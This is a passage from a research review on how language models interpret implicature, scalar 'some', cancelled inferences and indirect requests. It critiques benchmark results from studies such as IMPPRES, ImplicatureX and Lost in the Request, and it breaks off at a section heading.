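Much of the evidence on "some" comes from entailment tasks, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, built a test of this kind, called IMPPRES, with more than 25,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. Each pair has two labels, one for a literal reader and one for a pragmatic reader. These are four of the pair types for "some" and "all":

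| First sentence | Second sentence | Literal label | Pragmatic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| some | not all | neither | follows |
| some | all | neither | contradicts |
| all | some | follows | contradicts |
| some | none | contradicts | contradicts |

The last row is a control, since both kinds of reader should give the same answer.

Jeretič and colleagues tested BERT, an early language model, after training it on MultiNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs. BERT reliably treated "not all" as following from "some", though MultiNLI has hardly any examples of this inference. When three experts examined 200 of its pairs, at least two of them agreed on an implicature in only three pairs, none of which involved "some" and "all". But BERT also seemed to treat "or" and "and" as synonyms, so it hadn't learned how such words work in general.

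BERT's result shows that an entailment task doesn't have to produce literal answers. Datasets like MultiNLI usually define inference loosely, as what a person would ordinarily conclude, partly so that untrained people can do the labelling. BERT learned the task from those labels, whereas newer models get written instructions, which can define inference much more strictly.

*Neither True nor False* (Nakshbandi, An and colleagues, October 2026) mainly examines sentences such as "The hearts were red" when only three of five hearts are red, but it also includes 100 items that test "some". In one, the model reads that five hearts were drawn on a card and that all of them were red, then judges "Some of the hearts were red" as true, false or neither. Answering "true" means taking "some" literally.

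Seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, gave the literal answer, "true", in all 700 responses when they had no worked examples and did not reason first. When Nakshbandi and colleagues had the models reason step by step, Llama 3.1 gave a different answer on 15% of the items, and no other model did so more often.

The prompt explains much of this. All four versions told the model that it was "a strict logician" and should not use common sense assumptions, so the study can't show what the models would have done without that instruction. Because it was already established that every heart was red, a model also couldn't infer from "some" that some weren't. It could only object that "some" was an odd word to choose, and the prompt gave it no reason to. The 700 answers therefore show that these models can apply the literal meaning of "some", but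 they are very little evidence of what the models would take a speaker to mean by it.

### Literal and pragmatic answers from one model

A model's answers can be fully literal on one test and fully pragmatic on another without being inconsistent, because the two tests may pose different questions. "Some teenagers criticize Guy" doesn't guarantee that not all teenagers do, so "not necessarily" is the right answer if the question is whether that must follow. But the sentence is good evidence that the speaker believes not all of them do, so "yes" is a reasonable answer if the question is what the speaker believes. Yes/no answers exaggerate the difference, since a listener who gives "not all" a probability of 0.94 could answer "no" every time the question requires certainty and "yes" every time it is about what is likely.

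If wording explains the conflict, changing only the question should change the answers. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the best data for checking this, although it is mainly about how longer thinking affects the reading. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with thinking switched off.

| Sentences | Question | Pragmatic answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Some elephants are mammals" and similar | A yes/no judgement of the sentence | 3.3% |
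| The same | Completely right, a bit wrong or completely wrong? | 2.5% |
| IMPPRES pairs | Would you conclude that the speaker believes the second statement? | 38.8% |
| IMPPRES pairs | Does the second sentence follow? | at least 34% |
| IMPPRES pairs | Is it still left open whether the second statement is true? | near 0% |
| "Some" items by Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues | Is this interpretation true or false? | 100% |

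(Kou and colleagues don't give the fourth figure directly. Thinking made the model more literal on that question by 34 percentage points, so it must have started at 34% or higher.)

Wording matters in the middle rows. Asking whether something is "still left open" reduced the share of pragmatic answers from 38.8% to almost zero. The phrase may invite a logical answer, or the model may have tended to answer "yes" when the pragmatic answer was now "no". But asking whether the second sentence follows did not make the model answer literally, even though the answer options specified that it "must be true if the first is true".

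The wording of the question also affects stronger models. When asked what follows, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave pragmatic answers on 0% to 9% of items, with either a little or a lot of reasoning. When asked what the speaker believed, their rates varied enough between settings to imply peaks of at least 15% for GPT-5, 19% for Sonnet and 11% for Opus. Part of Sonnet's increase came from a growing tendency to answer "yes", which also appeared when Kou and colleagues removed the speaker's sentence.

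But the largest gap in the table, between about 3% and 100%, can't be due to wording alone. Qwen3-8B accepted "Some elephants are mammals" under every wording that Kou and colleagues tried, even when asked whether the sentence was a good way to describe the facts, which is not a question about logic. Adults reject such sentences at rates between 54% and 100%, depending on the experiment. And the question that produced 100% pragmatic answers offered "true" and "false" as options, so those two words don't make a model answer literally.

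Differences between the test sentences explain much of the gap. Everyone knows that all elephants are mammals, so a pragmatic reader has to reject "Some elephants are mammals" as badly put, whereas in the last row the reader only has to accept a plausible belief. That belief may be plausible enough to guess, since Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues found that two larger models scored perfectly on these items without being given the utterance.

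The IMPPRES figure of 38.8% has a different problem. It averages over six types of pair, including one in which the speaker says "all" and the model has to conclude that the speaker believes "some" to be false. A person could draw every ordinary implicature of "some" and still reject that conclusion. If they also rejected the matching one for "none" and "not all", but gave the pragmatic answer on the other four types, they would score about 67%. The model's score is therefore closer to a normal human score than to 100%.

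Task wording therefore explains part of the conflict, and the choice of sentences explains at least as much. Kou and colleagues planned to test wording more directly, by comparing what happens when the question about an indirect answer is whether an interpretation is true and when it is what the speaker meant, but they didn't run the test.

They also ran a test that depends less on the wording, in which they varied what the speaker knows. The speaker who says "some" has checked either every object or only part of the set. A panel of at least five annotators found "some" misleading in all 12 of the full-knowledge scenarios they looked at, and fine in all 12 of the partial-knowledge ones. A model that follows Bob's reasoning should show the same difference. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B's rate of pragmatic answers differed by only 4.2 percentage points between the two conditions, and most of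 the other models also made little use of what the speaker knew. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which showed a difference of 84 points at low reasoning effort.

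## Conversational implicature and changes of context

When Alan asks Barb about the party and she answers "I have to work," she implies that she isn't going. This implication depends on Alan's question, and Barb's next remark may cancel it. A test of such inferences therefore has to include a conversation, and a thorough test also changes the conversation to see whether the model's interpretation changes with it.

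In *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, an early study whose materials researchers still use, Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022) gave models and 374 people the same multiple-choice questions. The questions covered white lies, indirect requests, irony, metaphor, jokes, the coherence of two sentences, and replies that break one of Grice's maxims. In one item, Leslie asks Jane about the man she was with last night, and Jane replies, "The latte is unbelievable here." The correct explanation is that Jane doesn't want to discuss him. The literal option is that she thinks it's the best latte in town, and another wrong option is that the man makes unbelievable lattes.

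The best models, Flan-T5 XL and OpenAI's text-davinci-002, performed almost as well as people on some tasks. Models generally did worst on jokes, irony and broken conversational maxims, and text-davinci-002 picked the right punchline only 55% of the time. When the larger models were wrong, they tended to choose the literal option, which was also people's most common mistake.

Hu and colleagues then removed the stories and kept only the remark and the question. Accuracy fell most for irony, followed by white lies and broken maxims, and the pattern was similar for models and 30 new participants. But when the researchers shuffled the words of the stories, the models still did reasonably well on most tasks. The models may have relied more on individual words than on what happened in the story.

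These items no longer separate the best models from people. Cao and colleagues reran them in 2026, leaving out five jokes that depended on puns. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 97% in English with its reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum, and got every joke right. The materials have been online for years, so its training data may have included them. Across all eight models in the rerun, most much weaker than Gemini, 79% of the errors on the English items were still literal readings.

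### Drawing an inference and withdrawing it

The stories in that test stay fixed, but people in conversation often qualify what they have just said. ImplicatureX, a dataset that Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues published in July 2026, tests whether models can follow such changes. In one example, Bo offers to help and Aya says that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, which implies that Bo could buy them. If Aya adds that Cai must have got around to it by now, Bo has much less reason to go to the shop.

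The dataset has 271 items. For 144 of them, the researchers took short constructed exchanges from earlier test sets and added cancelling lines. Another 50 come from recorded telephone conversations in which one of the callers said the cancelling line. In one, "We're close to the golf course" implies that the family plays golf near home, until the speaker mentions that the house is taking up their time. The remaining items are 46 uses of "some" and 31 passages from the *Wall Street Journal*. Two linguists checked the first batch, and one of them checked the rest. As a result, the researchers replaced 18 implicatures and 27 cancelling lines and dropped seven items.

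For each item, the model reads the exchange and a proposed interpretation and answers "True" or "False". It counts as recognising the implicature if it gives the implied belief a probability above one half, and as recognising the cancellation if the cancelling line lowers that probability at all. It must do both to count as revising its belief.

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, as well as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with and without thinking. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, was the newest. On "some" and the newspaper passages, the best models matched people or beat them slightly. The conversational items were harder:

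| | Constructed: recognised | Constructed: recognised and revised | Telephone: recognised | Telephone: recognised and revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
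| Gemma 3 4B | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The study's main comparison includes only the largest and newest model of each family. The best of these models recognised 0.81 of the constructed implicatures and 0.60 of the telephone ones. The best scores for both recognising and revising an implicature were 0.76 for the constructed ones and 0.40 for the telephone ones. Some smaller or older models, shown in the last three rows, did better. Qwen3-4B matched people at recognising the telephone implicatures, though there is reason to doubt that it understood them as well as people did.

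The table also shows that GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B, both with thinking, made most of their errors by failing to draw the inference in the first place. GPT-5.4 recognised 22 of the 50 telephone implicatures and revised 17 of those 22. Qwen3-32B revised 20 of the 21 it recognised, and people revised 36 of 39. Llama 3.3 70B recognised 30 but revised only 18 of them.

When scored on cancellation alone, GPT-5.4 gets 0.36 on the telephone items and Qwen3-32B gets 0.84. Most of that gap probably arises because GPT-5.4's probabilities were estimated from only ten answers each. If all ten answers were "False" to begin with, the estimate was already zero and no cancelling line could lower it, whereas for Qwen even a fall from 0.10 to 0.05 counted. The results fit this explanation. Qwen's probability fell on 22 of the 29 implicatures it had failed to recognise, and GPT-5.4's fell on 1 of 28. Explicit denials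 of the implied belief raised GPT-5.4's score only to 0.50, as expected if many of its estimates were already zero.

The same problem affects a finding that Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues emphasise, that models are better at keeping beliefs than at changing them. When an irrelevant remark followed a telephone implicature, GPT-5.4 kept its belief 96% of the time. When the remark should have strengthened or weakened the belief, they put its accuracy at 32% in both cases. (Their full results give 34% or 36% for weakening, depending on whether the model also had to recognise the implicature.)

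However, the criteria for keeping and changing a belief are very different. A model kept a belief if its estimate stayed on the same side of 0.5, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 would pass. A model that rejected every belief would pass too, and Qwen3-0.6B, which recognised none of the implicatures in the dataset, scored 1.00 for keeping its beliefs. To count as a change, GPT-5.4's estimate had to move in the right direction, but an estimate already at 0 couldn't fall and one already at 1 couldn't rise. Qwen3-32B with thinking shows no such imbalance on the telephone items. It kept its belief 84% of the time, lowered it 84% of the time and raised it 68% of the time. GPT-5.4's 96% and 32% are therefore weak evidence that it holds on to its beliefs too firmly.

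With only 50 telephone items, a score of 0.60 has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the gap between Llama 3.3's 0.60 and people's 0.78 is of borderline significance. The gap between 0.40 and 0.72 for recognising and revising is probably too large to be due to which conversations the researchers happened to pick.

The human scores are also uncertain. Five people rated each item without the cancelling line and a different five rated it with the line, so a small change in the average could reflect who did the rating. Overall, though, the ratings dropped clearly, from mostly above the raters' own averages to mostly below. Because those averages were the threshold, the 0.78 doesn't mean that people thought 78% of the telephone implicatures were more likely true than false.

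### Answers without the conversation

When Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues hid the context and the utterance and asked what the models already believed, seven smaller models matched the perfect scores of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B on "some". One of the seven, Llama 3.2 3B, gave the expected answer only 48% of the time when it did see the utterance. The conversational items gave a more interesting result:

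| | Telephone: with conversation | Telephone: without | Constructed: with conversation | Constructed: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.44 |

Gemma 3 4B accepted nearly every belief even without a conversation to support it. Its score of 0.70 on the telephone items, one of the highest in the study, is therefore weak evidence that it can follow a conversation. Llama 3.3 scored 0.60, slightly below its score without the conversation. GPT-5.4 scored lower than either, but the share of beliefs it accepted roughly doubled when it was given the conversation, as we would expect if the model is drawing inferences from what people say.

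These comparisons are rough, because the question changed along with the conversation. The question of whether an unknown family plays golf near home also has no right answer. Still, ranking the models by recognition score alone would put Gemma 3 4B well ahead of GPT-5.4 on the telephone items, even though the control suggests that GPT-5.4 made more use of the text.

### One question in several contexts

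Another way to test whether models use context is to keep the words the same and change the situation. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) does this with questions. A father who sternly asks "Have you done your homework?" while his daughter is playing a game means that she should stop and do it. A teaching assistant who asks the same question after noticing that he posted the wrong assignment means that he didn't want anyone to do it.

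GPT-4o wrote most of the material. Arai and Ren picked 30 everyday questions, and GPT-4o expanded them to 300. For each question, the researchers chose intentions far from its ordinary meaning, from a list that included insulting, offering and apologising. GPT-4o then described situations in which a speaker would have each intention and wrote what the speaker would be implying. It could decline if no such situation made sense. Each item has five possible answers. The wrong ones are the question's ordinary meaning and comments that would fit the question in other situations, so a model can't find the right answer from the question alone.

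Annotators then answered the items, and Arai and Ren kept the 819 on which at least four out of five people agreed. From these they chose 400 hard ones for the main test, favouring items where people had disagreed with GPT-4o's intended answer. OpenAI's o3 did best on these with 67%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 65%. GPT-5 and GPT-4o both scored 62%, and people averaged 88%. (The paper's introduction gives GPT-4o 76%, which doesn't match its table of results.)

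Arai and Ren selected the items in a way that widened this gap. If at least four of five people agree on every item, the average person must agree with the majority at least 80% of the time. A set that favours items where people rejected GPT-4o's answer will also be hard for GPT-4o, and probably for models that interpret situations similarly. On the full annotated set, GPT-4o scored about 82%.

The mistakes are more informative than the scores because the models read too much into remarks, whereas Hu and colleagues found models reading them too literally. In one item, an older sibling "confidently" asks a younger one struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent who had earlier ignored a child's request for louder music asks, with a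 sheepish expression, for the volume to be turned down. People took this as a request, but a model took it as an apology. In both cases the model gave too much weight to a single word in the description. When Arai and Ren told models to be charitable and ignore irrelevant details, the smaller models improved considerably, but the larger ones hardly improved.

Arai and Ren also report that models can write plausible situations for an implied meaning but often fail to recover that meaning when they read one, though their numbers don't establish this gap. There is good reason to expect it, since a writer starts with the intention and can add cues until it is obvious, whereas a reader has to decide which details matter. But people agreed with GPT-4o's intended meaning 81% of the time on an ordinary sample of items, while GPT-4o's score of 62% as a reader comes from items chosen to be hard. On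 the full annotated set, which also leans towards difficult items, people agreed with GPT-4o's intended meaning 67% of the time. If its score of 82% as a reader comes from the same items, as it seems to, GPT-4o was better at reading situations than at writing them.

A separate comparison with human writers supports the same conclusion. Sixteen people wrote situations for some of the same questions and intentions, and other people compared these with GPT-4o's. The raters found GPT-4o's situations more novel in 37% of comparisons and less novel in 22%, with no clear preference in the rest. But they thought a listener would be more likely to infer the intended comment from the human-written situations.

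### Replies with and without words

In *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning*, Eo and Lim (2026) built 50 everyday scenarios, each with four kinds of reply: words, silence, an emoji and a described action. In one scenario, somebody asks for help with moving house at the weekend. The verbal reply is "Oh, my legs hurt", and the silent one is three dots. In another, somebody asked to write ten pages a day responds by pointing to a broken laptop. The model chose among five interpretations of each reply.

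| | Verbal reply | Non-verbal replies (average) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.96 | 0.37 |

Small models had the largest drops, of almost 60 points. The drop was 23 points for o3, 18 for Qwen2.5-72B and 8 for people. The study appeared in June 2026, but its newest models are from the first half of 2025. Silence was the hardest kind of reply, averaging 0.45 across models, followed by facial expressions at 0.51 and actions at 0.67. An action often shows the reason for the refusal, as the broken laptop does, whereas the model has to infer the meaning of the three dots from the request alone.

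Some of these errors may come from the answer options. In the three models whose mistakes Eo and Lim analysed, more than half of the wrong answers were vague descriptions, such as "A is asking a question, and B is not responding to it." That description is accurate, but the instructions asked for the underlying intent. A model that chose it may have misjudged how much interpretation the researchers wanted. A few worked examples in the prompt noticeably helped the closed models, o3 most of all, but didn't help the smallest models. The improvement would make sense if the closed models could interpret silence but hadn't understood the task.

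The prompt also told the models to assume that both people were faithfully taking part in the conversation. All four models that Eo and Lim retested did worse without that sentence. In a real chat, no one gives that assurance, and three dots might only mean that the other person is still typing.

### Which tests models pass

Models have done much better at the party game Wavelength. One player sees a number on a scale between two opposites, such as 0 for hot and 100 for cold, and gives a clue to help another player guess it. For the number 70 on that scale, one clue was "early winter", and people guessed 76 on average. *On the Same Wavelength?* used 100 such problems with 40 human guesses for each. Without reasoning first, the largest models came close to human accuracy, and the best model in each family typically gave average guesses that correlated with people's at above 0.9. Adding the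 calculation from the Rational Speech Act model did not significantly improve accuracy, perhaps because the models' guesses were already concentrated on a few numbers.

However, the clues were unusually clear. The researchers collected about six for each problem, had 15 people guess from each clue, and kept the one that brought people closest to the target. The game also gives the listener only one clue and one guess, so it doesn't test whether a model can revise its guess.

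Models were weaker at giving clues. Human listeners missed the target by an average of 9.0 points with the selected human clues and 15.5 points with clues written by Qwen3-32B. The model's figure fell to 11.6 when it reasoned first and the researchers weighed 32 candidate clues by how a listener would interpret them. Since the human clues were the best of about six, an ordinary person's advantage over the model would be smaller than these figures suggest.

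Models don't always need a clear cue. Cao and colleagues also wrote 60 questions about dialogue from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, and all eight models they tested did worse on these than on the constructed items for the same phenomena. Llama 3.3 70B scored 27% on jokes, 48% on irony and 47% on broken maxims. But Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 78%, 95% and 87%, while ten native speakers averaged 66%, 85% and 79%. On a Chinese sitcom, Gemini beat native speakers on jokes and irony and came within a percentage point of them on maxims. The researchers changed the characters' names and condensed the scenes but kept the original lines, and the correct answer to each joke is the punchline from the show, so Gemini may have memorized some of the lines.

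Gemini's result makes it harder to attribute the poor scores on the telephone items to long or messy dialogue alone. Sitcom writers include cues so that a large audience will understand what is implied, whereas two people on the telephone are talking only to each other, so many of the telephone implicatures are probably weaker. People recognised fewer of them than of the constructed ones (0.78 against 0.91).

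The true-or-false format can turn a slightly weaker inference into a failure. Suppose a model assigns a 40% probability to the family playing golf near home, and 20% to each of three other explanations. It would choose golf on a multiple-choice test and be marked correct, but in ImplicatureX it would answer "False" and be marked wrong. The format can't fully explain GPT-5.4's poor score, because the model scored 0.81 on the constructed exchanges with the same kind of question. But if its estimates for the telephone items were often just below one half, a modest loss of confidence could explain much of the drop to 0.44. Giving GPT-5.4 the same 50 items as multiple-choice questions would show whether it does, but none of these studies did so.

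## Indirect requests and instructions that rely on context

In the tests described so far, a model only had to say what a remark implied. When a remark implies a request, an assistant also has to carry out that request.

### How a remark comes to count as a request

The philosopher John Searle explained indirect requests using the conditions that any sincere request must meet. The listener must be able to do the thing, and the speaker must want it done. A speaker can therefore make a request by mentioning one of these conditions. "I'd like the salt" states the speaker's wish, and "Can you pass the salt?" asks about the listener's ability. At dinner the answer to that question is obvious, so asking it would be pointless unless it were also a request. "This soup needs salt" mentions neither condition. It gives a reason for wanting salt, and the listener has to infer the request from where the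 salt is and who can reach it.

People use "Can you" for requests so often that hardly anyone has to work out that it is a request. Linguists call such forms conventional, and they call hints like the one about the soup non-conventional.

A model can miss an indirect request, for example by treating the remark about the soup as a verdict on the cooking, or it can recognise the request but do only part of it. Suppose a user tells an email assistant, "Priya still doesn't have the budget, and her meeting's at three." An assistant that finds the file and reports where it is has understood that the user wants something done, but it hasn't sent Priya the budget. The second failure is easier to overlook because the reply may sound helpful.

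### Telling a request from a statement

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*, tested whether models recognize indirect speech acts by putting the same Korean sentence in two situations. In one example, Younghee asks her husband what the weather is like and he says, "It's nice outside." In the other situation, he has been lying on the sofa all day and she says the same words to suggest that they go out. The dataset has 120 such pairs. The indirect use is a request or suggestion in a third of them, a promise in another third, and an expression of feeling in the rest, as when guests who have just tasted a friend's cooking say that he is a chef. The model chose from four descriptions of what the speaker was doing, which always included the literal and the indirect one.

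A model that took every sentence literally would score 100% in the direct situations and 0% in the indirect ones. Most of the 12 models, all from 2024 or earlier, tended toward literal readings. GPT-4 scored 85% in the direct situations and 58% in the indirect ones, Mistral Large 84% and 56%, and Llama 3 8B 68% and 31%. Claude 3 Opus was the exception, with 69% and 75%, similar to the 75% and 80% of the 52 human participants. Opus made more mistakes than GPT-4 in the direct situations, so it may just have been more likely to read a second meaning into any sentence.

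Hidden requests were the hardest type for people (72%) and for the models. Opus scored 63% on them and 88% on hidden expressions of feeling, while Mistral Large scored 38% and 75%. Some of the difficulty comes from the answer key. In one item, a restaurant worker tells people waiting in line, "It's sold out," and the answer marked correct is that he is suggesting they go elsewhere. All 52 participants and all 12 models answered that he was providing information. He is surely doing both, but the format allowed only one answer. When four of the models explained the speaker's intention in their own words, human graders gave Opus 90 points out of 100. (The figure in the abstract is 65%.) The graders awarded partial credit, so this score isn't comparable with the multiple-choice results.

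Much of the context in a real conversation is visual, so *Read the Room, Read the Image* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) pairs each remark with a picture of the situation and asks models to choose the speaker's intention from four options. The benchmark, READI, has 45 English and 57 Korean items at three levels of indirectness. Level 1 remarks use a conventional form, such as "Can you open the window?" Level 2 remarks mention something related to the action, as in "I wish we had some fresh air." Level 3 remarks mention nothing related to the action, as in "The air feels stuffy," and the listener needs at least two steps of inference.

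| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, all eight models | 80% | 85% | 45% |
| English, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 | 93% | 100% | 70% |
| English, five small open models | 73% | 77% | 33% |
| Korean, all eight models | 77% | 58% | 50% |
| Korean, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 | 100% | 86% | 75% |
| Korean, five small open models | 65% | 42% | 34% |

On average, accuracy holds up until level 3 in English but drops at level 2 in Korean. The researchers attribute the earlier drop to the cultural knowledge that Korean hints require, but much of it comes from the small open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 lost 14 points between levels 1 and 2 in Korean and still scored 75% on the most indirect remarks. Each level has an average of 15 English and 19 Korean items, so a few unusual items could change any of these figures. The correlation between level and accuracy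 in Korean was not statistically significant.

Models also needed the pictures less than the researchers intended. When the researchers swapped the pictures at random, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 82% to 73% in English and from 78% to 65% in Korean, while Gemini 3's fell from 93% to 80% in English and from 88% to 81% in Korean. Guessing would give 25%. In one English item, which can be answered without the picture, a student asks to borrow someone's notes for an hour to catch up, and the right answer is that she wants to borrow the notes.

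When models made errors at the higher levels, they mostly took the remark literally again, as a description of the situation. Sometimes they read a complicated hidden purpose into a simple remark.

### Doing everything the request asks for

Choosing the right description of a request doesn't show that a model would carry it out. Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, measured this in October 2026 by rewording tasks for email assistants while keeping the facts and the expected outcome the same. They used three existing tests:

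- EnronQA has questions about a person's email archive. A search program finds five emails and the model answers from them. Chen and colleagues used 400 questions.
- ToolTalk has conversations in which the agent must make particular tool calls, which are commands to other programs, such as one that sends a message. A conversation counts as a success only if the agent makes every required call and takes no incorrect action. They used the 50 conversations in its hard set.
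- WorkBench has office tasks in a simulated workplace, and grades the final state of the mailbox and other records. They used its 90 email tasks.

GPT-5.4-mini rewrote each request in ten styles. In the indirect style, it replaced the question or command with a hint, a stated need, an expression of uncertainty or an observation. An automatic check rejected any rewrite that lost a number or another protected detail. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the rewrite still made exactly the same request and had the intended style. Rewrites in four of the styles, including the indirect one, also had to read like something a person would type. Two of the researchers labelled 120 rewrites. They agreed completely on whether the intent was the same, and 80% to 83% of the time on style and naturalness.

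The table shows the results for GPT-5.6-terra, the study's main model, as percentage-point changes from the original wording. The explicit rewrites control for the effect of rewriting itself.

| | Original score | Explicit rewrite | Indirect rewrite | Formal rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnronQA | 92.8% | +0.3 | −3.2 | −1.0 |
| ToolTalk | 52.7% | −2.0 | −22.4 | −13.9 |
| WorkBench | 90.7% | −2.6 | −10.7 | −12.2 |

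Indirect wording was the only style that significantly lowered the score on all three tests. It also lowered the scores of GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi-K2.6 on the two tests they took. On ToolTalk, GPT-5.4-mini lost 19.7 points and Kimi-K2.6 lost 14.3. Kimi-K2.6 lost only 1.5 points on EnronQA, which could be due to chance.

The ToolTalk figure looks worse than the others partly because of the scoring. A conversation has about four user turns, and one missed call fails the whole conversation. An agent that handled each of four turns correctly 85% of the time would complete 52% of conversations. At 74% per turn, it would complete 30%, so a loss of 11 points per turn can produce a drop of 22 points per conversation. The 95% interval for the ToolTalk drop is also wide, from 11 to 35 points.

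On ToolTalk, the agent failed mainly by omitting required calls. With indirect wording, GPT-5.6-terra made a smaller share of the required calls, down 11.3 points, while its rate of incorrect actions rose by 3.0 points, which was not significant. The other two models showed the same pattern. An agent that misunderstood hints would presumably take some wrong actions as well as fewer right ones, so the result looks more like incomplete work than misreading. But 49 conversations could easily be too few to detect a small rise in wrong actions.

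The evidence from WorkBench is less clear. Indirect wording rarely stopped the agent from acting, as the share of tasks with no tool call rose only from 0.4% to 1.5%. It lowered the match between the agent's calls and the correct ones by 8.4 points, but this measure doesn't distinguish missing calls from incorrect ones. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that the task failed, since casual wording lowered the same measure by 14.8 points but task accuracy by only 0.4 points. WorkBench does show that indirect wording didn't lead to more unwanted changes in the records.

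With formal wording, the share of tasks in which the agent made no tool call rose to 12.2%, which is about as large as the loss in accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that both styles hurt performance by making the request less explicit. An indirect rewrite often removes the original verb, while a formal one usually keeps it but moves it into a subordinate clause, as when "send the report" becomes "I wanted to ask whether you could send the report."

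In one test, household agents had more trouble with hints than with polite requests. Kim, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, reworded instructions such as "put a book in sidetable" for models with 1.5 to 24 billion parameters acting in a simulated home. Performance fell only slightly when the rewording kept an explicit request, as in "could you put a book in the sidetable?" Among changes to how the action was expressed, "is the book in the sidetable yet?" and "the sidetable is currently missing a book" hurt performance most. Calling the book a "novel" hurt it even more. Without context, though, "is the book in the sidetable yet?" is an ordinary question, and an agent could reasonably look and answer "no".

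### Whether the hints resemble real ones

How much the 22-point loss matters depends on how often people talk to an email assistant this way. In *Making Task-Oriented Dialogue Datasets More Natural by Synthetically Generating Indirect User Requests*, Mannekote, Nam and colleagues (2024) say that people often make remarks such as "It's cold in here" when they carry out tasks together. Existing datasets had too few of these hints, so they proposed linguistic criteria for machine-written ones. They thought that large models could already handle such requests and that the small models in virtual assistants struggled. The results for GPT-5.6-terra now call that view into question.

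There is less evidence about how people hint to chatbots. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) classified 2,000 English prompts from ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share. Indirect requests rose from 34.3% in 2023 to 41.7% in 2025. But their category includes "Can you translate this song?", the fragment "translate song" and song lyrics pasted in with no instruction. Only some of these prompts resemble the hints in *Lost in the Request*. Pasting in lyrics and relying on the model to guess the task is a different kind of indirectness.

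Chen and colleagues' criteria for rewrites also allow a range, from "I was wondering what...", which most people would hear as a plain question, to much vaguer hints. Their rewriting model had to keep every name, date and number, which makes the rewrites easier to interpret than real hints, since people who hint often leave out details the listener already knows. But people also tend to hint when the situation makes the request obvious, as an open window does for "It's cold in here". The rewriting model removed the command without adding anything to the situation, which makes the rewrites harder in that respect.

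The checks don't show whether the hints are fair. GPT-5.4 accepted about 99% or more of the indirect rewrites as natural, but it comes from the same developer as the model that wrote them. On WorkBench, only 64 of the 90 indirect rewrites passed all the checks, mainly because rewrites that hid the operation often also left unclear which record to change. The results still list all 90 tasks. If the other 26 kept their original wording, the true loss on the reworded tasks would be about 15 points instead of 10.7. If they used rejected rewrites, part of the loss would come from requests whose meaning had changed. A direct test would give human assistants the same hints and count how many tasks they complete, but the study didn't do this.

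### What users preferred

If models lose track of an unstated purpose, stating it should improve their replies. Hota and Jokinen (2025) tested this in *Implicature in Interaction* with three classes of purpose. Information-seeking messages call for an explanation. Direction-seeking messages, such as "I don't know how to start this assignment", call for steps to take. Expressive messages, such as "That was surprisingly fun", call mainly for acknowledgement.

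Fifty-one people sorted 30 messages, written for the study, into three classes. On the median message, 72% of them chose the most popular class, but on the least clear one only 43% did. GPT-4o agreed with the most popular choice on 26 messages and GPT-4 on 22. GPT-3.5 agreed on 10, the number expected from guessing at random among the classes.

The researchers then had five models answer each message, either with or without being told its class. On five-point scales, 84 people rated the replies higher when the model had been told the class. The gains were modest. Replies to direction-seeking messages gained 0.25 points for relevance and 0.40 for quality, and replies to expressive messages gained 0.36 and 0.33. Replies to information-seeking messages gained 0.21 and 0.07, neither of which was statistically significant. The differences in gains between the classes may be due to chance.

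When 29 other people compared pairs of replies, they chose the one written with the help 67.6% of the time. That figure doesn't estimate how often users in general would prefer such replies, because Hota and Jokinen used only ten pairs, drawn from those whose ratings had differed by more than two points. Some of the messages also weren't hints. One describes trouble with deadlines and then openly asks for strategies and tools, so telling the model to provide steps may have helped simply as advice on writing a good answer. The researchers also supplied the class, so the models never had to infer it, and a model that guessed wrong might offer a plan to someone who wanted sympathy.

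### Adjusting to the speaker

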